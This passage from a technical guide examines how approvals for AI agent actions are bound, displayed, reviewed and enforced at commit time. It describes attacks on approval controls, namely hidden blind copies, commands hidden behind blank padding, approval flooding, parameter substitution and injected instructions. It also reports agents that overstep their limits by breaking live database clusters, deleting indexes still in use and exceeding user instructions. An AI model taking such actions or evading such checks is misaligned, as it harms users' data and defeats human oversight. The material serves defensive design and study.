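A ledger is useful to the company that runs it, but an auditor, insurer or business partner has to trust that the company hasn't altered it. Schrock's authorization receipt would give outsiders evidence they can check themselves. The receipt contains the full action, the signed approvals, a record that the nonce has been used, and proof that the receipt appears in a signed log.

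Anyone with the log's public key and a trusted list of approvers' keys can check the approval record offline. They recompute the action's digest, confirm that each approval refers to it, and verify the signatures. They also confirm that the requester was not an approver, that enough people approved, that the log entry is genuine, and that the signing and the commit happened within the validity period. A refusal is also signed and final, so nobody can later turn a denied request into an approved one.

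The receipt shows what was valid at the time of the commit. If the company revokes an approver's key an hour later, the receipt still passes. It also links the approval to a key, not directly to a person, so it depends on an accurate list of which key belongs to whom. Schrock therefore requires the approver's organisation, rather than the company operating the approval service, to control that list. Otherwise, the operator could add its own key under an approver's name. A valid signature also cannot prove that the approver's screen showed the action correctly, which Schrock considers the most serious risk in the protocol.

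The protection this scheme offers depends on where the approval is checked. In the strongest version, the service that performs the action verifies the approval itself. For vol-17, this would require the cloud provider to support the format. A check in the company's own adapter is weaker, because someone who controls the adapter's code can bypass it. In the weakest version, the receipts only document what happened.

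The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard, and it carries the usual notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Schrock is its only author and works for EMILIA Protocol, the company named after the protocol. The July 2026 version expires on 7 January 2027.

The evidence for the protocol is also incomplete. Formal models show that its sequence of states prevents reuse and self-approval, but they don't cover the list of keys, the log or the link between the approver's device and the signed record. The reference software lacks three required features. Versions of the verifier in three programming languages give the same results on the published tests, but all three come from the same project. On 2 July, another organisation announced an independent version,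 but it was unfinished when Schrock published the draft.

### Payment mandates, Microsoft's design and agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues tested two more established designs on their own computers. The first was Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a signed mandate states what an agent may pay for. A mandate can approve one payment, or it can leave some details open within set limits and work like a bounded permission. AP2 stores the amount as a single whole number and identifies the payee by an identifier instead of a name. In the tests, it rejected every attempted payment outside the signed limits. However, a budget for several payments works only if the software using AP2 keeps a running total. Also, AP2's sample approval screen shows the payee's name, although the mandate relies on the identifier.

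Microsoft's action-bound approval design, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, is closer to the approval for vol-17. Its digest covers the whole action, so any change after approval causes a mismatch. Each approval works only once. If the policy requires a person's decision, a language model's recommendation cannot replace it. The researchers considered this the strongest outside design they tested. Apart from the number format, its main gap was the lack of a limit on how many approval requests an agent can open, which Microsoft leaves to the surrounding software.

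Developers who use neither design usually rely on the approval function in their agent runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, mainly to find out whether anything except the approver's own edits could change an action between approval and execution. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that a model's behaviour could not affect the results, and read the code of the tenth.

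Eight runtimes could be tested for whether they tie an approval to the exact action. Three passed, one protected the approved action against some changes but not others, and four failed. The three that passed use different methods. OpenAI's Agents SDK links each call's identifier to one fixed set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. With its approval function for running code, Microsoft's AutoGen executes exactly the code that the approver saw. The Model Context Protocol SDK keeps the arguments on the server, but the user's "yes" does not identify an action, so the protection depends on the server executing the action it requested approval for.

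Five runtimes also had weak protection against reusing an approval. The approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, so single use depended on the run's saved state. Two others avoided the problem by asking for approval again on every call. Based on the researchers' reading of the documentation and code, none of the runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify, and most stored an approval as a yes-or-no value.

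Updating the software did not always solve the problem. A published warning about one runtime listed the affected versions, but researchers found the same weakness in two later releases. A team should therefore test its own installation by approving a harmless action, changing one argument, and confirming that the system refuses to execute the changed action.

The audit examined each runtime's documented approval function, so a team that adds its own safeguards may be better protected than the results suggest. Storing each approval with a nonce and allowing only a trusted service to resume a paused run can close several of the gaps. The researchers also built a competing gateway. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

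## What the approver sees and who should approve

An approval can pass every check on its signature and digest even if the screen showed the approver a different action.

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange where several people had to sign each transfer from its offline reserves. Bybit said the attackers had disguised the signing interface so that it displayed the correct address while the signers approved a transaction that changed the program controlling the wallet. Safe, which supplied the wallet software, later traced the attack to the compromised computer of one of its developers. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea. The signatures were genuine and covered the malicious transaction exactly. Requiring several signers did not help, because they all relied on the same interface.

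### Building the screen from the record

With trusted rendering, code that the agent cannot alter generates the approval screen from the prepared action. Anything the agent writes about the action appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues also require that two different actions never produce the same screen.

Common tools don't guarantee that approvers see the details of the action they are approving. In one test, a server used the Model Context Protocol's form prompts to request approval for two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another. The two requests were identical, and both payments went through once the user accepted. The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so the finding applies only to developers who use forms for such requests.

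A bad screen for vol-17 could look like this:

> **The agent wants to use "delete volume"**
>
> "I'm removing the unused staging volume to free up space. Nothing depends on it, so this is safe."
>
> Approve · Always allow · Deny

The agent wrote the only description, and it contains no identifier. The storage engineer would see the same screen if the agent had prepared the deletion of a production volume. Showing the raw command would help only a little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents handle files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In one report, the prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a Python setup script, and the paper points out that approving that command authorises whatever code the script contains.

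A better screen uses the prepared action and the validator's findings:

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Title | Delete 1 volume: "vol-17", 40 GB, staging |
| Request | "Delete vol-17, the unused staging volume" (developer, Tuesday, 10:00) |
| Will disappear | vol-17 and everything on it |
| Will remain | The 02:00 snapshot and every other volume, snapshot and service |
| Options | Delete snapshots too: No. Detach services first: No. |
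| Checks, read at 10:05 | No service attached for nine days (last: orders-test). No configuration file, scheduled job or template names vol-17. |
| Recovery | Only from the 02:00 snapshot. Nobody has tested restoring it. |
| Agent's explanation (untrusted, may be false) | Closed until the approver opens it |
| Choices | Deny · Approve this deletion once, before 14:00 |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. The recovery line follows this suggestion, and here it gives the engineer a specific reason to wait. The screen also shows when the checks were made, so an engineer who opens it at 13:00 can see that the readings are three hours old and ask for new ones.

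An attacker who controls the agent can also hide text inside the fields. In one attack, the agent put a dangerous command behind 3,000 blank characters to push it off the screen. The card designed by Kodathala and colleagues replaces such a run of blanks with a marker that gives its length. It also puts every recipient, account or file in the title, and keeps field names chosen by the agent in a separate area so that nobody could mistake one for an official label such as "Verified".

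At Bybit, the attackers altered the software that drew the screen, so trusted rendering would not have been enough. Kodathala and colleagues state the same limit for their own design, in which the approver's phone signs a value derived from the digest but does not display the action. A malicious approval page could therefore show one action and obtain a signature for another. Approvers can reduce this risk by checking the record with an independent program on another machine before they sign.

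### Experiments with trusted screens

Kodathala and colleagues tested their card on 15 language models from nine vendors because some agent products already use models as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. It received each request once with only the agent's description, once with the trusted card, and once with the card but without the agent's explanation.

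In one attack, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description mentions only the boss. All 15 models approved the email when they saw this description, and all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

The models refused 30% of all attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. The card helped every model, and the weakest refused 90% with it. It helped least when the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, where the models refused 88%. A card can show which account a payment goes to, but the approver still has to know that the account is wrong.

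The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals resulted from the test material. The researchers had filled message bodies with text such as "report placeholder" to avoid using real content, and many models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

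#### The agent's explanation

The researchers also used simulated approvers, which are programs that follow fixed assumptions about how people behave. In these tests, a compromised agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting something else. When the approver compared the displayed action with the task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if trusted code wrote it. When the approver believed any visible explanation from the agent, the attack still succeeded 54% of the time with the trusted card, and removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

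This result conflicts with common advice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends showing reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because review without context becomes a formality. Trusted code can supply the data sources and consequences, but not the reasoning. The 15 language models made almost the same decisions with and without the explanation, so including it may do little harm if the approver reads the rest of the card, but nobody has shown that human approvers do read it. Keeping the explanation closed by default, as on the vol-17 screen, is a reasonable compromise until someone tests it.

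#### A second device

Many designs send the approval to the user's phone. In the experiments, this had no measurable benefit over a trusted screen on the computer where the agent runs. The two designs gave the same result in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered an "allow similar actions" option. But the attacker never controlled the computer's display in these experiments, so they did not test the main benefit of a second device. A phone still makes sense if that computer may be compromised, or if the company needs a signature that outsiders can verify.

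### How people handle approval requests

Kodathala and colleagues did not test any people. A person who sees dozens of requests a day may not read any card closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

Users accept nearly all requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they give plans more attention than single commands. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that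 skips permission checks, which avoids the prompts altogether.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

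The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check.

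#### More informative screens

People do better when the screen contains more relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file with its source and the user's original restriction.

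The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked each of them to judge six harmful and six legitimate requests:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log of steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
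| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action and adds a sentence connecting them, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It doesn't label the action as a violation. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the adjusted 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The benefit of adding any information at all is clearer, although the study was exploratory and only 20 participants saw each screen.

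Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than an engineer would see at work, so real reviewers may be less alert. Such a screen can also show a connection only if the software finds it. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, their software detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

Reviewers may not notice that they lack a crucial fact. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but in the failures the study describes, they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

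#### Flooding

An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending many requests and waiting for the approver to accept one. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such requests in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could test for one. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals.

Their own gateway allows one pending approval card per session and six calls per minute, and it locks out the agent after three refusals. Flooding a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks a change with requests succeeded every time without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. These rates depend on assumptions about the approver. The limits reduce the number of attempts but don't make any single decision more reliable.

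### Deciding which actions need a person

Companies can reduce fatigue by asking people about fewer actions. The usual method is to sort actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run but notify an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval. A company could apply the two criteria like this:

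| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | Runs automatically (editing a file in the agent's own project) | One person approves (deleting vol-17) |
| **High impact** | Runs and notifies an operator, or one person approves (changing a production setting) | Two people approve (deleting a production database and its backups) |

The same operation can belong in different tiers depending on where it runs. If the provider holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, as Railway now does, deleting vol-17 is reversible until the hold expires. The tier also depends on who can reverse the action. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, warns against calling an action reversible if the reversal depends on someone outside the company's control, such as a payee who may already have spent the money.

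The component that assigns the tier must not rely on the agent's judgement. AWS recommends fixed rules for this because text planted by an attacker could cause a language model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. A model can provide a second classification if the rules then check that classification.

Sorting actions badly can do more harm than asking too often. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to accept with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees barely improved on asking about everything, at 31%, and most of those successful attacks used actions that the rules allowed without a request. These figures depend on assumed rates of approver fatigue.

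Letting users choose the tiers may not reduce their work much either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

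People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action. For the timesheet, 17 of the 29 people with an "ask" rule approved the deletion, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group. People may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but the study did not establish the cause. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

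#### Irreversible actions without a person

Designers disagree about whether an irreversible action may ever run without a person's approval. In the summary of his single-author Internet-Draft, which is not a standard, Saha takes the strict position that an irreversible action is never executed autonomously. His reason is that an undo often fails to restore the earlier state.

The draft's detailed rules are less strict. They define four tiers:

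| Tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Observe | Reading only |
| Auto | Runs automatically and must be reversible |
| Auto-capped | Runs automatically within a budget |
| Confirm | A person must approve first |

The rule that sends irreversible actions to a person applies only to the "auto" tier. The definition of "auto-capped" does not mention reversibility, so a system could follow these rules and still, without asking anyone, make payments below a daily limit that it cannot recover. An action also counts as reversible once someone registers a way to reverse it, although Saha acknowledges that such methods can fail.

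In August 2026, Anthropic instead made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A language model reviews actions with real potential for harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. It targets irreversible and destructive actions in particular, but if it classifies one as authorised by the user, the action runs without an approval prompt.

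Anthropic's main argument is a comparison between its automated reviewer and human reviewers. In the experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because people may use the two modes for different work.

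Both positions can be right about different actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, while the storage engineer receives a single request that shows the target, the consequences and the recovery options. None of these experiments tested specialists on rare, well-described deletions, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how the engineer would perform. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Deleting vol-17 should require a person's approval, because the review takes a few minutes and could save data that nobody can recreate.

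### Who should approve

Separation of duties means that nobody can both request and approve the same action. Saha's draft requires the credential used to request a decision to be different from the one used to approve requests or stop the system. The developer has already decided that vol-17 is unused and would probably read the screen with that belief in mind. The storage engineer has not made that judgment and may know of a monthly job that still needs the volume.

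The approver has to know enough about the action to find a mistake. A manager who has more authority but doesn't know the storage system is unlikely to find one. A second approver helps most when that person uses different information. Two engineers who read the same screen can miss the same omission, and if someone has altered the screen, both will see the altered version.

Approvers may also be unavailable. AWS recommends a time limit on each request, after which the system contacts another reviewer or falls back to a safe action, usually blocking the operation. A missing reply must not count as approval.

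#### Automated reviewers

A language model can also act as the second reviewer. It doesn't tire, but the agent may be able to persuade it. Anthropic prevents this in auto mode by showing the reviewing model only what the user wrote and what the agent tried to do, without the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. The agent's justifications and instructions hidden in a web page therefore can't influence the reviewer directly. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer performed worse when the removed material was included.

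This also removes facts that a reviewer may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular identifier, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or invented it. A validator can fill this gap by querying the provider.

An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

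#### PGAIBench

*PGAIBench and AAA* (PostgresAI, November 2026) reports a test of separate roles on real database software. In the test, called PGAIBench, language models made changes to running clusters of the database system Postgres. Each cluster had a primary server, which accepts changes, and a second server with a copy of the data. Other programs kept both servers under load. Nikolay Samokhvalov, who wrote the report, is the chief executive of PostgresAI, which sells tools and services for Postgres.

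Acting alone, the models broke live clusters 13 times. Strong general ability did not prevent this. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score, but in all five attempts at one task it ignored an unstated requirement not to restart the server. Three of those attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during a rehearsal, and only because they exceeded a threshold the model had set.

Another failure closely resembles the risk with vol-17. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, the structures that let a database find rows quickly, because the primary server had recorded no use of them. Programs that read from the second server were using them heavily, but each server counts only its own use, so the primary server's records didn't include that activity.

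PostgresAI proposes dividing the work among three components:

| Component | What it does | Can it change the production database? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, a language model | Investigates, writes the change request and rehearses it on a copy of the cluster | No |
| Auditor, a different language model | Reads the request and the measurements from the rehearsal, then approves it, rejects it or sends it back | No |
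| Actor, ordinary code | Runs the rehearsals and applies only approved steps | Yes, and nothing else can |

The actor has the same role as the commit adapter. The rehearsal is also a check, because the actor automatically stops any change that breaks queries, holds locks for too long or interrupts copying between the servers.

PostgresAI replayed the models' changes through this arrangement. The rehearsal check and the auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. The auditor's own contribution is unclear because the rehearsal check stopped some failures without using a model. The replay also reused changes in which PostgresAI had already found the harm, so performance on new ones could be worse. The 378 others included some that nobody had classified as safe or harmful, so some of the approvals may have been wrong.

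The choice of auditor also matters. GLM-5.3 approved a table-locking change because the rehearsal had run quickly on a small table, but the same lock could block other programs for much longer on a large one. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked almost everything because it overreacted to ordinary noise in the measurements. Companies should therefore test an automated auditor on their own past changes, both harmful and harmless.

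#### Combining automated and human review

An automated reviewer can also check requests before they reach the human approver. AWS recommends filtering out requests that violate the rules, so that people see only the cases that need judgement. Saha's draft forbids asking a person to approve an action whose arguments already break a rule. For vol-17, the automated reviewer could reject the deletion or pass it to the storage engineer, but could not approve it.

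Filtering does not necessarily make people more careful with the requests that remain. In a third group in Yan's study, a language model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions, to the participants. Participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

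## Executing only if the checks still hold

Suppose the storage engineer asks for new readings, sees that no service uses vol-17, and approves the deletion at 13:00. At 13:01, a developer on another team attaches a test database to the volume. At 13:02, the commit adapter picks up the approved action. The digest matches, the signature is valid and the nonce is unused, but the deletion would now destroy the test database.

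Those two minutes are the check-to-use gap. Its length determines how likely the facts are to change. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length *g* is:

$$\Pr(\text{change}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

If someone starts using a given idle volume once every 30 days on average, the chance that this happens between the check and the action is about 1 in 240 for a three-hour gap, 1 in 21,600 for two minutes, and 1 in 8.6 million for 0.3 seconds. An attacker, however, can cause a change during the gap deliberately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites work on ten open-source browser agents in which a web page could change between the agent's plan and its action, and attackers could exploit this.

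The commit phase must therefore execute the stored prepared action, not a newly generated one, and check the action's conditions again at the point where the effect occurs.

### Sending the stored action

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a failure called parameter substitution. For example, an agent with permission to drain a test server (take it out of service) presents that permission but names a production database server as the target. In the paper's design, a gateway with the same role as the commit adapter compares every parameter with the signed permission and rejects the request if any parameter differs. If they all match, fixed code translates the approved record into one specific call to the target system.

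The action can also change without an attacker. If the software resumes the agent after the approval and tells it to go ahead, the model writes the tool call again. It might leave out the "Delete snapshots too?" setting, and the provider would then apply its default. An adapter that reads the stored record avoids this.

The translation also needs protection, because the same record could lead to a different deletion if someone updates the tool's description and gives a field a new meaning. The permission in He and Yu's design includes a digest of the description, so the request fails if the description has been replaced. This detects changes to the company's own description, but not unannounced changes to the provider's service.

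### Credential confinement

If the agent also holds the credential for deleting volumes, every earlier phase is optional. The agent could prepare a correct record, receive a refusal from the storage engineer, and delete vol-17 anyway by calling the provider directly. Credential confinement means that only the commit adapter can use the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues outline three ways to achieve it, which a company can combine:

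| Method | How it would work for vol-17 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | A trusted service gives the adapter a token tied to this one deletion | The provider may not offer such narrow tokens |
| Network restriction | The agent's machine can reach the provider's deletion interface only through a proxy that checks the approval | The agent may have access to another machine without this restriction |
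| Operating-system sandbox | The agent's tools cannot read the credential and can only ask the adapter to act | Someone may leave a second credential inside the sandbox |

All three fail if another route to the provider remains open. He and Yu list direct programming interfaces, command-line credentials, remote sessions, subagents (agents that the first agent starts), administrators' programs and inherited tokens. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file was one such route. A company therefore has to inventory everything that can delete a volume, and He and Yu leave that work to whoever deploys their system. He and Yu tested three bypass routes on one computer, while Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test confinement.

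The adapter doesn't need the credential until late in the process. He and Yu's gateway first compares the request with the permission and marks the permission as used. It obtains a credential for the target system only after that, then checks the current policy again and sends the request. In a test with 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 permissions, exactly one attempt per permission succeeded.

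The gateway never restores a used permission, even if it fails to obtain the credential. After a brief network fault, the storage engineer might therefore have to approve the deletion of vol-17 again. For a rare deletion, this small inconvenience is worth accepting to ensure that one approval cannot lead to two attempts.

### Three commit guards

A commit guard checks a condition at the moment of execution and blocks the action if the condition no longer holds. Choosing the condition is the difficult part, because most changes to a system are irrelevant to the action.

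Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, and then waits for approval. If the customer's display name changes in the meantime, or the company lowers the limit to £90, the refund is still justified. If the company lowers the limit to £50, or a colleague issues the refund first, it is no longer justified. The paper calls any change to a record the agent has read a version conflict. A decision conflict is a change that also removes the justification for the action.

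Zheng and colleagues compare three guards that treat such changes differently:

- The any-change guard compares a counter that rises with every change anywhere in the system, and blocks if it has moved.
- The version guard blocks if the version number of the target record has changed.
- The predicate guard evaluates the safety conditions again, and blocks if any of them is false.

In their example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot of a dataset, making it the one that other programs use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that the policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. The predicate requires the first three facts and an intact snapshot. One of three changes then occurs before the commit:

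| Change before the commit | Is promotion still safe? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails, and the record moves to version 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter changes, and the record moves to version 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the record stays at version 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

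All three guards prevent the unsafe promotion. Only the predicate guard allows both of the safe ones.

#### The conditional write

The guard has to be part of the write itself. If a program first reads the record, finds that everything is in order, and then sends a separate command to change it, there is still a gap between the two. In the PostgreSQL database, a predicate guard for this promotion could look like this:

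```sql
UPDATE resources
SET fields = fields || '{"promoted": true}',
    version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'snapshot-1'
  AND fields @> '{"validation": "PASSED", "promoted": false,
                  "policy": "ALLOWED", "integrity": "OK"}'
  AND NOT fields @> '{"promoted": true}';
```

The `SET` clause applies the effect, using `||` to merge the new value into the record's fields. The `WHERE` clause is the guard, using `@>` to test whether the record contains the listed values. The last line checks that nobody has already applied the effect. This check is redundant here because the line above requires "promoted" to be false, but some operations have no such precondition.

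The database reports how many rows it changed. One row means the promotion happened, and zero means the guard blocked it. If another program is changing the same row, PostgreSQL in its default mode waits for that program to finish and then checks the conditions against the new version of the row. It doesn't recheck other tables in the same way, so the search for references to a file needed a lock.

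The version guard replaces the last two conditions with `AND version = 17`. The any-change guard replaces them with a comparison between the global counter and the value the software recorded earlier.

### Results with changes forced into the gap

Zheng and colleagues implemented all 16 of their operations in PostgreSQL and had a second program make a change at the worst possible moment. For a method with a separate check, this was between the check and the write. They tested each method on 3,520 scripted decisions. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 of them and was harmless in another 1,600. In the remaining 320, nothing changed.

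| Method | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the row, check, write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

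The separate check, also called a preflight check, was as unsafe as no check. The record was still valid when the check read it, and all 1,600 harmful changes arrived afterwards.

The version guard blocked 80% of harmless changes, but that figure depends on the test's mix of changes. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, the guard blocked all 1,280 that altered the target record and none of the 320 that altered only monitoring data. It would block far fewer in a system where people rarely make harmless changes to the target record. Lyu, Ren and colleagues report a similar result with the same limitation. In 210,000 runs, a rule that made the agent plan again after any version change discarded all 84,000 actions that were still justified, but those runs repeated only 15 cases.

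The predicate guard's perfect result also needs a caveat. A change counted as harmless if it left the predicate true, so a correct predicate guard could hardly fail. However, it let through every hazard that the contract did not mention. The version guard stopped some of those, because it can detect changes that the contract does not cover. For a rare deletion such as vol-17's, where a false alarm causes a delay of only a few minutes, an adapter could reasonably use both guards.

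The last two methods rely on features of the database. A row lock makes the other program wait until the action is complete. If the provider handled vol-17 this way, the developer's attempt to attach the test database would wait and then fail, because the volume would no longer exist. This would be inconvenient but would destroy no data from the new database. With a serializable transaction, the database detects that two programs have interfered with each other and makes one try again. Both methods require the adapter to run its check inside the target's database, which a cloud provider is unlikely to allow.

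#### Version numbers from the model

The version guard in that table used the version number the runtime recorded. The 4.9% of unsafe writes mentioned earlier got through when the guard used the number in the model's proposal instead.

Suppose the model reads the snapshot at version 17 but mistakenly writes 18 in its proposal. The snapshot then fails a new validation, and the record moves to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18 and allows the promotion. If the record had stayed at version 17, the guard would have blocked the promotion needlessly.

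Qwen and Gemma models copied the number almost perfectly and caused unsafe writes in at most 1.1% of decisions. In a separate test, Llama-3.2-3B caused them in 14.8% of decisions with one set of proposals and 31.7% with another. A better model reduces the problem, but recording the number in ordinary code removes it with almost no overhead.

### Conditions in other systems

A conditional write can check only the facts in its own database. Companies often keep permissions elsewhere, so Zheng and colleagues also tested a method that first checked a separate permission service and then made the conditional write with all the other clauses. This method led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions, which were the 320 trials in which someone withdrew the permission after the service had responded but before the write.

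The version guard blocked these withdrawals only because the test also recorded each one in the target's own row. A company can't rely on that because, as Lyu, Ren and colleagues point out, a change to a refund limit in one system need not alter the version number of an order in another. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that a decision to allow an action is valid only for the effect it authorises and the policy state it was based on. The target therefore has to check the permission as part of the write, or something has to keep the permission from changing until the write is complete.

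Lyu, Ren and colleagues recommend blocking an irreversible action if neither is possible. Applied strictly, this would forbid the deletion of vol-17 permanently, because the provider cannot see the company's register of legal holds. He and Yu's approach is more practical. They classify each check by its position relative to the effect, so that a company can decide which level an action requires:

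| Level | Position of the check | Example for vol-17 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The target checks the condition as part of the change | The provider refuses to delete a volume while a service is attached |
| B | The adapter checks just before sending the request | The adapter confirms that the developer still has permission, that no legal hold applies, and that no configuration file names the volume |
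| C | Someone observes the result afterwards | The observer confirms that the snapshot still exists |

The attached test database should be the easiest problem to catch, if the provider blocks deletion while services are attached and checks for them in the same operation as the deletion. The prepared action must also set "Detach services first?" to "No", because if the provider detached the database automatically, the check would no longer block the deletion.

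Sometimes the adapter can close a gap at level B by first preventing a fact from changing and then reading it. For example, if the provider lets customers protect a snapshot from deletion, the adapter can protect the 02:00 snapshot, confirm that it exists, and then delete the volume. If the adapter checked first, the snapshot could disappear before it was protected.

The tool-merging defence in *Mind the Gap* mainly shortens the delay between a check and the action that depends on it. A language model examines all ordered pairs of tools and labels those that could form a vulnerable sequence. When an agent later starts such a sequence, a merged tool replaces the two calls, so the agent no longer spends time reasoning between them. But if the merged tool still sends two requests to an outside service, a short gap remains and the check is at level B.

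#### Two safe actions that conflict

Guards that examine one action at a time can miss a conflict between two actions. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each have approval to drain a different server. Both confirm that all three servers are healthy before either starts draining, and both then proceed, which leaves only one server running. Neither agent changed its approved target or used an approval twice.

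The same could happen with storage. If vol-17 and vol-18 held the only two copies of a dataset, an agent could delete each one because the other still existed. Preventing this requires a shared reservation, or a target that checks the number of remaining copies as part of each deletion. KedgeFlow does not yet have shared reservations.

### Results with random timing

The 45.5% figure measures what happens when a change falls into the gap, but not how often one does. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which changes arrived at random. Up to 16 programs each made about 20 changes per second, while four agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds between reading a record and acting on it.

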